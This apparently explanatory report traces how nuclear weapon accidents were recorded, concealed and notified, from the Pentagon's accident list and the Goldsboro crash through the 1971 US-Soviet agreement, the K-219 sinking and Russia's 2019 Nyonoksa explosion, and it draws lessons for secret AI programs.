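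The United States confirmed in a letter to the Danish government that it had kept nuclear weapons in Greenland, but warned that if Denmark published this information, Washington would "neither confirm nor deny its validity", according to Kristensen's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*. Denmark published the details anyway, 30 years after the weapons were gone.

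### The list of 32 accidents

The Department of Defense's main public record of these events is *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. It briefly describes 32 accidents and emphasizes that none caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

*How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the first list, in 1968, had 17 accidents. The Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977. The explosion of a Titan II missile in its Arkansas silo in September 1980 prompted the Pentagon to prepare the list of 32, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). Some of the additions were old accidents that earlier lists had missed.

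The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained internal records through the Freedom of Information Act for *Command and Control*, his 2013 book on nuclear weapons safety. The numbers in those records are far larger, but they are not all counts of the same thing.

| Record | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's public list | 1950-1980 | Accidents | 32 |
| A once-secret Pentagon list | July 1957 to March 1967 | Accidents and incidents, however minor | About 1,000 |
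| Records Schlosser described in his book | 1950-1968 | "Significant" accidents and incidents | At least 700 |
| A report ordered by Sandia, a weapons laboratory | 1950 to March 1968 | Weapons involved in "significant" events | At least 1,200 |

The figure of 700 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), which also reports that 1,250 weapons were involved. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) gives the figure for the Sandia report. One crash can involve several bombs, so these figures do not show that the Pentagon hid more than 1,100 accidents.

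Most of the gap comes from the definition of an accident. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser called many of the thousand events mundane, but said some were really serious. He also said that 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear material in it. Dropping such a bomb into the sea counts as a Broken Arrow. A lightning strike on an armed missile technically does not, though Schlosser thinks it would be more likely to set off a nuclear explosion. The official definition covers events in which something burned, broke or went overboard, but it is a poor way to find the ones that came closest to catastrophe.

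Definitions don't explain every omission from the list, however. In January 1961 a fighter at Lakenheath, an air base in England, dropped its fuel tanks on the runway when the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put them out before the bomb's explosives could detonate. The accident seems to meet any definition of a Broken Arrow, but it is not on the list, and according to Schlosser the American and British governments both denied it had happened. He thinks accidents abroad are easier to hide. Maggelet and Oskins found that the list also leaves out four failed launches of Thor missiles in 1962 from Johnston Island, a US territory in the Pacific, although the Pentagon had told reporters about at least two of them at the time.

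### Goldsboro, in public and in private

Three days after President John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. According to the short summary in the Pentagon's list, one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, the other fell free and broke apart, and there was no explosion. A reader would take it for a bad plane crash in which the bombs had worked as they should.

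Engineers at Sandia had examined the parts within weeks. Their February 1961 report, which the National Security Archive published in 2014, found that the breakup had started the arming sequence in both bombs. Cords attached to the aircraft had pulled out the safety pins, as they would in a real attack. The bomb with the parachute then went through its arming steps, and only one switch, still set to "safe", prevented an explosion. In the other bomb, the impact had turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but had also wrecked the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

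An engineer named Jones wrote in a 1969 memo, which Schlosser obtained, that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. He worried that a short circuit during the breakup could have thrown the switch. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, described the margin as "the failure of two wires to cross".

The switch was there to prevent an explosion and did so at Goldsboro, but the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents, so this success was weak evidence that such switches were reliable. The public summary contains no false statements about this, but it omits the arming sequence, which is why the accident mattered.

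### Whether secrecy slowed the repairs

Secrecy kept information from people whose job was safety. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, relied on accident data that the armed services were reluctant to supply. Carlson recommended a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for building the weapons. The National Security Archive could not establish whether or when the Pentagon created one.

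Decades later, Schlosser showed the list of a thousand events to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, whom he calls Sandia's two leading safety engineers of the Cold War. Both men had security clearances and an obvious need to know, but neither had seen the list before, and they had never heard of many of the events.

Reassuring assessments circulated more easily than warnings. In 1958 the military was introducing *sealed-pit* weapons, in which the nuclear material sits permanently inside the explosives instead of being inserted shortly before use. That August, an officer told President Dwight Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Carlson's study six months later was less reassuring, and described safety as a matter of "playing percentages".

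Still, the secret reports did lead to safer weapons. The Sandia analysts at Goldsboro urged the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, that removed the cords. After Palomares and Thule, officials set a formal standard limiting the annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. Designers developed new safety devices and explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. Schlosser himself says that today's weapons are far safer than the old ones. These improvements did not require the public to know how a bomb's switches worked, and publishing a switch's weaknesses might have helped a saboteur.

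The internal system was slow, though, even when the engineers had the facts. In the mid-1970s Sandia identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, they could do more studies and make improvements gradually. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history published in 1987 found that the same four weapons were still a concern. The military wanted weapons that were ready to use at once, and replacing them would have been expensive. These reasons contributed to the delay more than secrecy did.

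Publicity may have pushed officials to act. Goldsboro came closer to a nuclear explosion than Palomares or Thule, but the two foreign accidents, which contaminated allied territory in full view of the press, set off the broad safety review. The Air Force also ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons after Thule. The contamination and diplomatic damage could explain this without the publicity, and bombers were becoming less important as missiles improved. Even so, officials had known about the danger at Goldsboro for seven years without facing outside pressure.

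Carlson's study hints at why they preferred it that way. It warned that public and diplomatic reactions to a nuclear accident could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". It also warned that another country might mistake an accident for the start of a war, a danger that silence would make worse.

### What the public can learn now

The Pentagon must confirm the presence of a nuclear weapon that endangers an American town. The public still depends on leaks and records requests to learn about less visible events. The official list of accidents ends in 1980, and the Pentagon says there has been no Broken Arrow, its term for a nuclear weapon accident, since then. Defense Department Instruction 5230.16 does not require it to publish a yearly count of Bent Spears, which are less serious incidents, or any account of individual ones.

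In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where the missiles sat unguarded for hours. There was no fire and nobody was hurt. The public learned of the flight because someone told the *Military Times*.

The U.S. Air Force's *Palomares* page now has reports on the radiation that personnel received at Palomares and Thule, which are useful to veterans with medical claims. The State Department's internal history of the two accidents, written in 1985 to draw lessons for embassies, is also public, apart from two deletions about Thule. The history was secret for years, so the host countries did not have access to its lessons.

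The history of where the United States kept its nuclear weapons abroad remains harder to obtain. The National Security Archive complains that special rules protecting information about the military use of nuclear weapons have kept even the names of most host countries secret. A foreign government that wants to know what a 1965 accident on its soil might have involved may still have to rely on its own archives.

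## The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents

On September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in a public, nine-article agreement to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapon accident that could start a nuclear war. This is a useful precedent for secret AI programs because each government agreed to admit failures in its most secret weapons to the rival they were aimed at. But the duty covers few accidents, and neither government has to explain what went wrong.

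### Why both governments wanted it

The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and dealt mainly with limits on long-range missiles and on defenses against them. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), President Richard Nixon's White House felt political pressure to reach some kind of settlement because opposition to the Vietnam War was growing and support in Congress for missile defense was uncertain.

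Accidental war was an easier subject than missile limits because a government could reduce that danger without giving up any weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which reprints the text with a short history, describes a shared fear that even with elaborate precautions, a technical fault, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorized act could set off a nuclear war. The delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the *hotline*, the direct communications link that Washington and Moscow had established in 1963.

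The Soviet Union initially wanted more than an exchange of information. In April 1970 its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called for joint and separate measures to prevent accidental and unauthorized launches, and for agreed courses of action if one happened. He also wanted measures against a "provocative attack", in which a third country might draw the two superpowers into war. His only concrete example was a geographic limit on submarine patrols, according to an editor's note to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), a report to Nixon by the American negotiator Gerard Smith.

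Washington wanted much less cooperation than that. In May it had Smith's delegation revise a statement to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems", according to a 1973 document published by the National Security Archive. Then Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the note almost suggested an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts.

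Kissinger raised the note with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in July. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kissinger expected little trouble over the technical means of notification but thought the political arrangements would be a significant change in international relations. Dobrynin replied that he also had doubts about the note and that Moscow would drop any offending clauses.

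That left a modest agreement about notification, which the negotiators had largely settled by the summer of 1971 while still arguing about missiles. In August, Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt prepared papers on new instructions for Smith. Sonnenfeldt's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) shows that Smith could initial a separate executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States would sign after consulting its allies and Congress.

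The agreement took effect on the day it was signed. The United States registered it with the UN the following January, according to the United Nations' *Agreement on measures to reduce the risk of outbreak of nuclear war* (1972), so anyone could read what each side had promised. By contrast, the notes about nuclear flights that the United States had exchanged with Denmark three years before the agreement were secret.

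### What the articles require

Under Article 1, each government agrees to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". It does not have to describe the safeguards to the other side or allow inspections. This protects real secrets, because a description of how a weapon's locks work could help somebody defeat them. But the article sets no minimum standard, so the Soviet Union would have had no grounds to complain about the slow US repairs to unsafe weapons in the 1970s, even if it had known of them.

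Article 2, the agreement's main provision, requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of certain incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation. The government that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage.

Article 3 covers missile warning systems. Each government must notify the other if its system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, provided the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. The notifying government may have done nothing wrong and may be the one that is frightened. It must also reveal sensitive information, since reporting interference lets its rival know that a radar may not be working properly.

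Article 4 requires advance notice of a planned missile launch only if the missile will fly beyond the launching country's territory and toward the other country. The Soviet Union could test a missile over thousands of miles, from its European north to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific, without giving notice, because the missile came down on Soviet soil.

Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents" and requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. Either side may inform the other or ask for information when it thinks the risk of war justifies doing so. The other side has no duty to answer, but the article gives a worried government a recognized way to ask before it puts its forces on alert.

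Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the two governments send less urgent ones however they like, including through diplomats. The American end is at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. The two governments first used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967, so by 1971 they knew it worked in a crisis.

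Under the last three articles, the governments will hold consultations "as mutually agreed", the agreement has no end date, and it enters into force on signature. The agreement creates no body to settle disputes and sets no penalty for failing to notify.

### When Article 2 applies

An event must meet three conditions before Article 2 requires a notice:

1. It is an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident".
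2. It involves a "possible detonation of a nuclear weapon".
3. It "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war".

Because Article 2 uses the words "possible" and "could", it covers some near misses in which no weapon explodes. It sets a low threshold for how likely the disaster was, but strictly limits what kind of disaster counts. Unlike Article 3, it does not limit the risk to a war between the two signatories, so an American missile flying toward China by mistake could meet all three conditions.

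| Condition | Lost bomb that cannot detonate | False missile warning | Unauthorized missile launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, unauthorized or unexplained? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible detonation of a nuclear weapon? | No | No, unless somebody prepares to fire in response | Yes |
| Could it create a risk of nuclear war? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Must the government notify under Article 2? | No | No, though Article 3 may require it | Yes |

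If a bomber in trouble drops a bomb with no nuclear material in it into the sea, the American code word for the accident is Broken Arrow, which by definition does not meet the third condition. An accident that does meet it should be labeled a Nucflash. The officer who picks the code word therefore also makes a first guess about whether the United States has to notify Moscow.

The 1968 crash at Thule shows how hard that guess can be. Only the bombs' conventional explosives went off, and "detonation of a nuclear weapon" most naturally means a nuclear explosion. The case that the crash created a risk of war is stronger than it first appears, because the bomber was watching the base's warning radar. If it had hit the base, headquarters could have lost contact at the same moment with both the radar and the crew who were supposed to explain why the radar had gone silent.

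In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning system, which then displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Article 2 did not apply because no nuclear weapon had gone astray. Article 3 seems to be made for such a case, but it refers to the detection of "unidentified objects" and to interference, and the 1979 alarm involved neither. A sensible official would read the article to cover false alarms, since an imaginary attack can start a war as easily as an unidentified satellite, but a lawyer who wanted to avoid embarrassment could argue that it did not. After the false alarm appeared in the press, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about it.

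The Soviet government was no more forthcoming four years later, when a new satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened. That false alarm, in September 1983, became public only in the 1990s. In both cases the officers on duty quickly recognized the error. A government that knows an alarm is false can tell itself that the risk of war has passed, but the other government would still like to know that its rival's computers can report an attack that isn't happening.

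If a crew fires a nuclear missile without orders, all three conditions clearly hold. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so the notice is useful only if it reaches the other country's leaders within minutes. The launching government must also try to destroy the missile, but as far as is publicly known, American missiles on alert don't carry the self-destruct devices that test missiles do.

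Notice of an accidental missile launch is the notice that the other side would have most reason to doubt. Including the missile's course, target and expected arrival time would make the warning more believable and help the other side protect people. The agreement does not require any of these details, though a government that was telling the truth would have good reason to supply them.

### What is left to each government

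Article 2 omits the phrases "as it deems necessary" and "in its view", which appear in Articles 1 and 5. As written, it requires the government to notify if the conditions hold, regardless of anyone's opinion. In practice, the government that had the accident is often the only one that knows enough to apply the conditions, and no outsider can check its judgment.

A government may also learn too late how serious an accident was. After the Goldsboro crash in 1961, engineers needed weeks to establish how close the bombs had come to a nuclear explosion. If the agreement had existed then, officials might reasonably have decided on the first day that nothing needed reporting. By the time they learned how serious the accident was, there was no longer a risk of war. Article 2 does not require a government to reconsider and send a late notice, so the agreement is a poor way to learn about near misses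 whose seriousness becomes clear only in a laboratory.

The 1971 agreement never requires a government to reveal the cause of an accident, the weapon's design or the lessons its investigators drew. It does not set a minimum content for the first message or require a second one. The government does not have to inform its own public, or a third country where the weapon fell. The agreement also leaves recording and reviewing the accident entirely to that government.

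There are good reasons to require only notice of an accident. Nobody knows the cause in the first few minutes, and a duty to explain it would delay the warning. Governments were also far more likely to agree to report an accident than to explain why it had happened. But notice alone does nothing to prevent the next accident. If one superpower discovered that a common type of switch failed in fires, it could keep the discovery to itself while the other went on using similar switches.

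The agreement applies whatever the cause of the incident, so it would cover an unauthorized launch caused by an AI system as well as one caused by a mutinous crew. But if an AI-guided drone with conventional weapons attacked the other country's ship by mistake, Article 2 would not require notice, because no nuclear weapon would be involved. Such an attack could also start a war.

### France and Britain

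Kissinger and his staff kept the agreement bilateral. When France showed interest in joining in 1972, Kissinger wrote to the American ambassador in Paris to explain why Washington opposed this. His letter is among the papers in Sonnenfeldt's *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement* (1972). Throughout the talks, Soviet negotiators had tried to word the text so that other countries could join. The Americans had resisted because they suspected a Soviet plan to isolate China, which was unlikely to sign.

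Kissinger also argued that the problems in the agreement were "hardly likely to arise between allies" who were in close contact. That was a reasonable judgment about accidental war, but it was less convincing about accidents in general, as the crash at Thule had shown. Sonnenfeldt made a better argument, that an agreement among allies should not be identical to one between antagonists. Allies can reasonably expect to hear about causes and repairs as well.

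Washington did not object to France making its own arrangement with Moscow. France and the Soviet Union made one on July 16, 1976, when their foreign ministers exchanged identical letters, according to *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). They then had the letters sent to the president of the UN Security Council, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 1976* (1976) shows.

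Britain took longer to reach an agreement. Hansard (1977) records that in January 1977 a member of Parliament asked the defense secretary, Fred Mulley, whether Britain would sign something similar, and Mulley replied that he had nothing to add to an answer given two months earlier. Britain and the Soviet Union signed their agreement that October. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had separate arrangements with all three Western nuclear powers, according to a later United Nations document. India and Pakistan eventually made their own agreement on nuclear accidents.

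Separate agreements suited governments that had different relationships with Moscow, but they left gaps. When the Soviet Union notified Washington of a missile launch, it did not have to notify Paris, even if the missile was heading for France's part of the Atlantic. The 1971 text also had no provision for new members, so China could not simply have signed it later if it had changed its mind.

### From the hotline to the risk reduction centers

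In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union reached a *common understanding* about the 1971 agreement. This understanding is less well documented than the agreements before and after it. Arms control specialists generally describe it as clarifying that the two governments would also consult about nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorized groups. The addition was sensible because a bomb that belonged to neither government could still make each suspect the other.

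The two governments next set up a channel for routine messages. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had pressed for centers to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985. The foreign ministers signed an agreement in September 1987, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on April 1, 1988. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defense ministry.

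The centers exchanged faxes by satellite, on terminals of the same make and model. A device kept each message secret in transit by mixing it with random data from a floppy disk. Each government supplied the disks or other key material through its embassy, and neither had to reveal the codes it used for its own secrets. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so no translator could introduce an error before the message left.

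The 1987 agreement requires these centers to carry only notices of missile launches, under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement and under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. It does not require them to carry accident notices, which fall under Article 2 of the 1971 agreement. The centers were not meant to manage crises or replace the hotline, which remained the channel for heads of government. This division makes sense for a stray missile, because a president needs to know about it within minutes. It is less helpful for an accident that is worrying but not urgent enough to wake a president.

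The 1987 agreement partly fills that gap by letting each side voluntarily send other messages through the centers "as a display of good will". Either government could therefore use the centers to explain a fire at a missile base or a drone that had strayed off course, without negotiating a new treaty. All messages are confidential unless the two governments agree otherwise. This makes it easier to send an embarrassing message, but outsiders are less likely to know whether either government has ever sent one.

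In May 1988 the two governments also closed the gaps in Article 4. The U.S. Department of State's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* explains that earlier agreements covered only some launches. Under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, for example, a government had to warn ships and aircraft to avoid an area but did not have to reveal that the hazard was a missile. The 1988 agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including those that stay over the launching country's own territory.

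The launching government must give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The notice is valid for four days, and the government does not have to report a cancellation. For a submarine launch, it need only identify a body of water or a quadrant of the ocean as the launch area. That is enough for a radar operator to recognize a test, but it doesn't help anyone find the submarine. The launching government also decides how large an impact area to announce.

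The 1988 agreement is much easier to apply than Article 2 because nobody has to judge whether a missile launch "could create a risk". The other side can also usually see the launch, so it will know if it wasn't notified. Accidents do require that judgment, and many would be invisible from abroad. Nor can a government announce an accident a day ahead.

### Submarine K-219

The best-known Soviet message about a nuclear accident went to Washington in October 1986, 15 years after the agreement. On October 3, a missile tube exploded on the Soviet submarine K-219 in the Atlantic, northeast of Bermuda, after missile fuel leaked into the tube. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The explosion and fire killed three of the crew. A fourth, Sergey Preminin, shut down the reactors by hand and died trapped in the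 compartment.

Gorbachev sent Reagan a message about the submarine fire. Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019) recounts that aides telephoned Reagan with the news at Camp David, where he was preparing a radio address about his upcoming summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986), Moscow assured the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. The Soviet news agency, TASS, announced the fire two hours later. The White House praised Moscow for its quick notice, and Reagan offered help.

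Sources disagree on how quickly the Soviets gave notice. The National Security Archive says they informed the American side immediately, on October 3. But Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) records the call on October 4, and The Harvard Crimson (1986) reported that the fire broke out on Friday morning and that Reagan learned of it on Saturday. The reports from the time are probably better evidence of when the president heard, though a lower-level official could have heard earlier. A delay of about a day was remarkably short by Soviet standards, but it would have been far too long if there had been a real danger of a launch.

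The submarine sank on October 6 while a Soviet ship was trying to tow it. That day the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, discussed what to say next. Gorbachev noted that Reagan had thanked the Soviets for their openness, and he thought it "expedient to act in the same manner" by informing the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and TASS. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted to tell Soviet citizens too.

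The Politburo also worried about secrets. Some members feared that the Americans would salvage parts of the submarine, but the head of the navy, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, assured them that the design was out of date. He was more concerned about some punched cards on board, which might have contained instructions for the missiles or material for secret communications. "Why are the punched cards not withdrawn from the submarine?" Gorbachev asked, according to a transcript quoted by the environmental group Bellona (2003). Bellona doubted that the cards would have been much use to anyone at a depth of 5,500 meters. The leaders could protect what they considered secret and still admit that the submarine had sunk.

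Members of the Politburo also asked whether water pressure at great depth could set off a warhead. Chernavin replied that navy experts had ruled out a nuclear detonation. The leadership was still asking about the risk after sending Washington a firm assurance, although the sinking had changed the circumstances.

K-219 is good evidence that a government can tell a rival about an accident in a secret program, but weak evidence that Article 2 works. If Moscow's assurances were sincere, it did not think a detonation was possible, so Article 2 did not require a notice. Article 5 might have applied, but it makes informing the other side optional. Neither Reagan's diary nor the National Security Archive's account of the Politburo meeting mentions the 1971 agreement.

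Other reasons explain the message better. Gorbachev had learned from the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April how badly secrecy could damage the Soviet Union's reputation. Reagan also linked the message to Chernobyl, writing in his diary, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." Both leaders wanted the summit to succeed. The burning submarine was also difficult to hide, because it was on the surface of the Atlantic and an American Navy ship, the USS *Powhatan*, was already in the area.

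Moscow acted similarly in April 1989, when another nuclear submarine, the *Komsomolets*, caught fire and sank off Norway. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Gorbachev sent brief messages to the leaders of Norway, Britain and the United States, and that the Soviets notified the IAEA. Norway had no nuclear weapons and no accidents agreement with Moscow like the American one, but it was the country closest to the wreck. The choice of recipients suggests that Soviet leaders were considering who would be alarmed rather than who had a treaty right to know. The British file containing Gorbachev's message and an official's advice on handling it stayed closed until July 2018, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *President Gorbachev message to MT* (2018).

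No use of Article 2 is publicly known. Either government may have used it without the public learning of it, because hotline messages are normally secret. It is also possible that no accident since 1971 has met all three conditions. Either way, nobody outside the two governments can point to a case in which the article prevented a war or even a misunderstanding.

### Whether it still applies

The agreement still appears to be in force between the United States and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations. It has no end date and no withdrawal clause, and neither government seems to have renounced it publicly. Pentagon rules still refer to the duty to notify Moscow. The hotline was also in force as of January 2020, according to Russia Matters.

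The 1987 and 1988 agreements are easier to leave, since either side can end them with 12 months' written notice. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, so the older agreements to warn each other about launches and accidents have outlasted the limits on the weapons.

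## Accidents outside the treaties: Russia in 2019 and India in 2022

The 1971 agreement applies only if an accident could start a nuclear war, but a much smaller accident can alarm a neighboring country. In August 2019 an explosion during work on a secret Russian weapon sent radioactive gas over a nearby city. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Russia and India had both signed agreements on notifying other countries, but no agreement clearly required either country to report its accident.

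### What the 1986 convention requires

The main treaty on warning other countries about radiation is the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Governments drafted it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union did not disclose for nearly three days. The treaty took effect in October 1986 and now has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Russia and India are both parties.

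Under Article 1, a government has to give notice if an accident meets three conditions:

1. It involves something on a list that includes nuclear reactors, fuel plants, radioactive waste, and radioactive isotopes used in medicine, industry, farming or research.
2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
3. The material has crossed or may cross a border, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

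The government must then notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". It must also promptly supply the details it has, including the known or assumed cause and, as far as practicable, the composition of the release. It may supply these details in confidence, so the convention allows some secrecy. The 1971 agreement does not require these details.

The convention's list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", with no exception for military ones, so it covers a submarine's reactor. It does not include nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1986 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the United Nations (1986) that Moscow had immediately notified his agency about its submarine accident in the Atlantic. He said it had done so "in the spirit of the Convention", which was not yet in force when the submarine, K-219, sank.

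The third condition depends on a forecast that the government has to make while it is still responding to the accident. Soviet delegation head Boris Shcherbina blamed the delay over Chernobyl on a failure to realize that contamination would spread beyond Soviet borders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). A government that made the same mistake today could sincerely believe it had no duty to warn anyone.

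### The voluntary clause for weapons

Under Article 3, governments "may notify" in the event of any other nuclear accident, including one involving weapons. Several countries wanted notification to be mandatory, but the conference referred their proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. India's delegate, Raja Ramanna, said the defense services of certain countries had apparently opposed including weapons, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987). He saw no real difference between a weapons accident and one at a civilian plant, since the fallout would be equally harmful.

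Ramanna criticized the omission, but his explanation for it is plausible. A government that had to report the composition of a release from a damaged bomb might reveal what the bomb was made of.

To meet the objections, the five recognized nuclear powers promised to give notice voluntarily. The promises differed in wording:

- Britain's was the most explicit. It said it would in practice report accidents to "military facilities or equipment", and it put this in a written declaration when it signed, as the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* circular shows.
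- The United States promised to report "any other nuclear accident" that had or might have radiological effects across a border, and the Soviet Union was prepared to report all accidents that risked a release across one, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987).
- China made a similar promise at the conference, and China's mission to the IAEA (1986) confirmed it in a note that November.
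- France planned to provide "appropriate information" about accidents likely to have significant effects across borders.

India signed the convention partly because of what it called a "solemn assurance" that the five nuclear-weapon states would report all accidents. India said it gave public declarations of policy the same weight as other international commitments. But the five had promised less than India described, because each promise covered only accidents whose contamination could cross a border. Russia's promise would not require it to report a warhead fire deep inside the country if the contamination stayed there.

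Enforcement is weak even where the duty is binding. The convention lets a party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France opted out of this procedure when they signed.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On August 8, 2019, an explosion occurred at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports seven deaths, and RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) reports at least five.

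The Defense Ministry first said that a liquid-fuel rocket engine had exploded and that no radiation had escaped. But officials in Severodvinsk, a city about 20 miles away, reported a brief rise in radiation on their website. They soon deleted the notice. They later told residents on the same site that a special commission had found no increase in radiation in the air, soil or water around the explosion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019).

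Two days after the explosion, the state nuclear company, Rosatom, said that five of its employees had died and that the accident involved "isotope power sources". On August 13 the state weather service, Roshydromet, reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly reached four to 16 times its normal level. The peak was about 1.78 microsieverts an hour, less than a passenger typically receives on a long-haul flight. The dose in the city was therefore small, and officials could have said so on the first day.

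People closer to the accident had more reason to worry. In a video that began circulating on August 19, the commander of the military base advised villagers to keep away from the shore because equipment from the test had washed up there. Residents also said the authorities had told them not to fish in the White Sea for the time being. Doctors told The Moscow Times (2019) that nobody had warned them their patients were victims of a nuclear accident. The doctors needed to know that these patients might be radioactive, though not how the weapon worked.

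### The silent monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect secret nuclear tests. Some of its stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and scientists can use the isotopes in those particles to identify the source of a release. Russia hosts several of these stations, which normally send their data to Vienna automatically.

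The two stations nearest the explosion stopped sending data two days after it. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that a simulation posted by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, suggested particles were then about to reach them. Two more stations later stopped sending data. Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* reports that only two of Russia's seven stations were sending data by August 13, which implies that a fifth had also stopped. Two had resumed by August 20.

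Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) called this explanation vague. A shared network can fail at several sites at once, so the number of silent stations does not prove that they were shut off deliberately. The timing is more suspicious, as is the Defense Ministry's control of the stations, since it was also responsible for the test.

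The Foreign Ministry then argued that Russia was not obliged to share the data. This is legally defensible, since the test-ban treaty has never entered into force and its sensors are not meant to detect accidents. But it is an odd argument to emphasize if the only problem was a broken connection.

Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion, according to a report republished by Bellona. He did not consider that a legitimate reason to cut off the data. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center in Monterey, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording but not passed on the results.

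### How outsiders worked out the cause

The two main theories among outsiders were that the device was an isotope battery, which produces power from the heat of a decaying material such as plutonium-238, or a reactor, which splits atoms. Data from the silent stations could have shown which it was, according to Meduza's *New Russian government data on August 8 explosion* (2019).

The official response initially misled some outside analysts. A scientist at the University of Vienna (2019), who kept a running analysis online, at first saw signs that pointed away from a reactor. Radiation in Severodvinsk had risen only briefly, and the authorities had apparently not handed out the iodine tablets that would be expected after a typical reactor accident.

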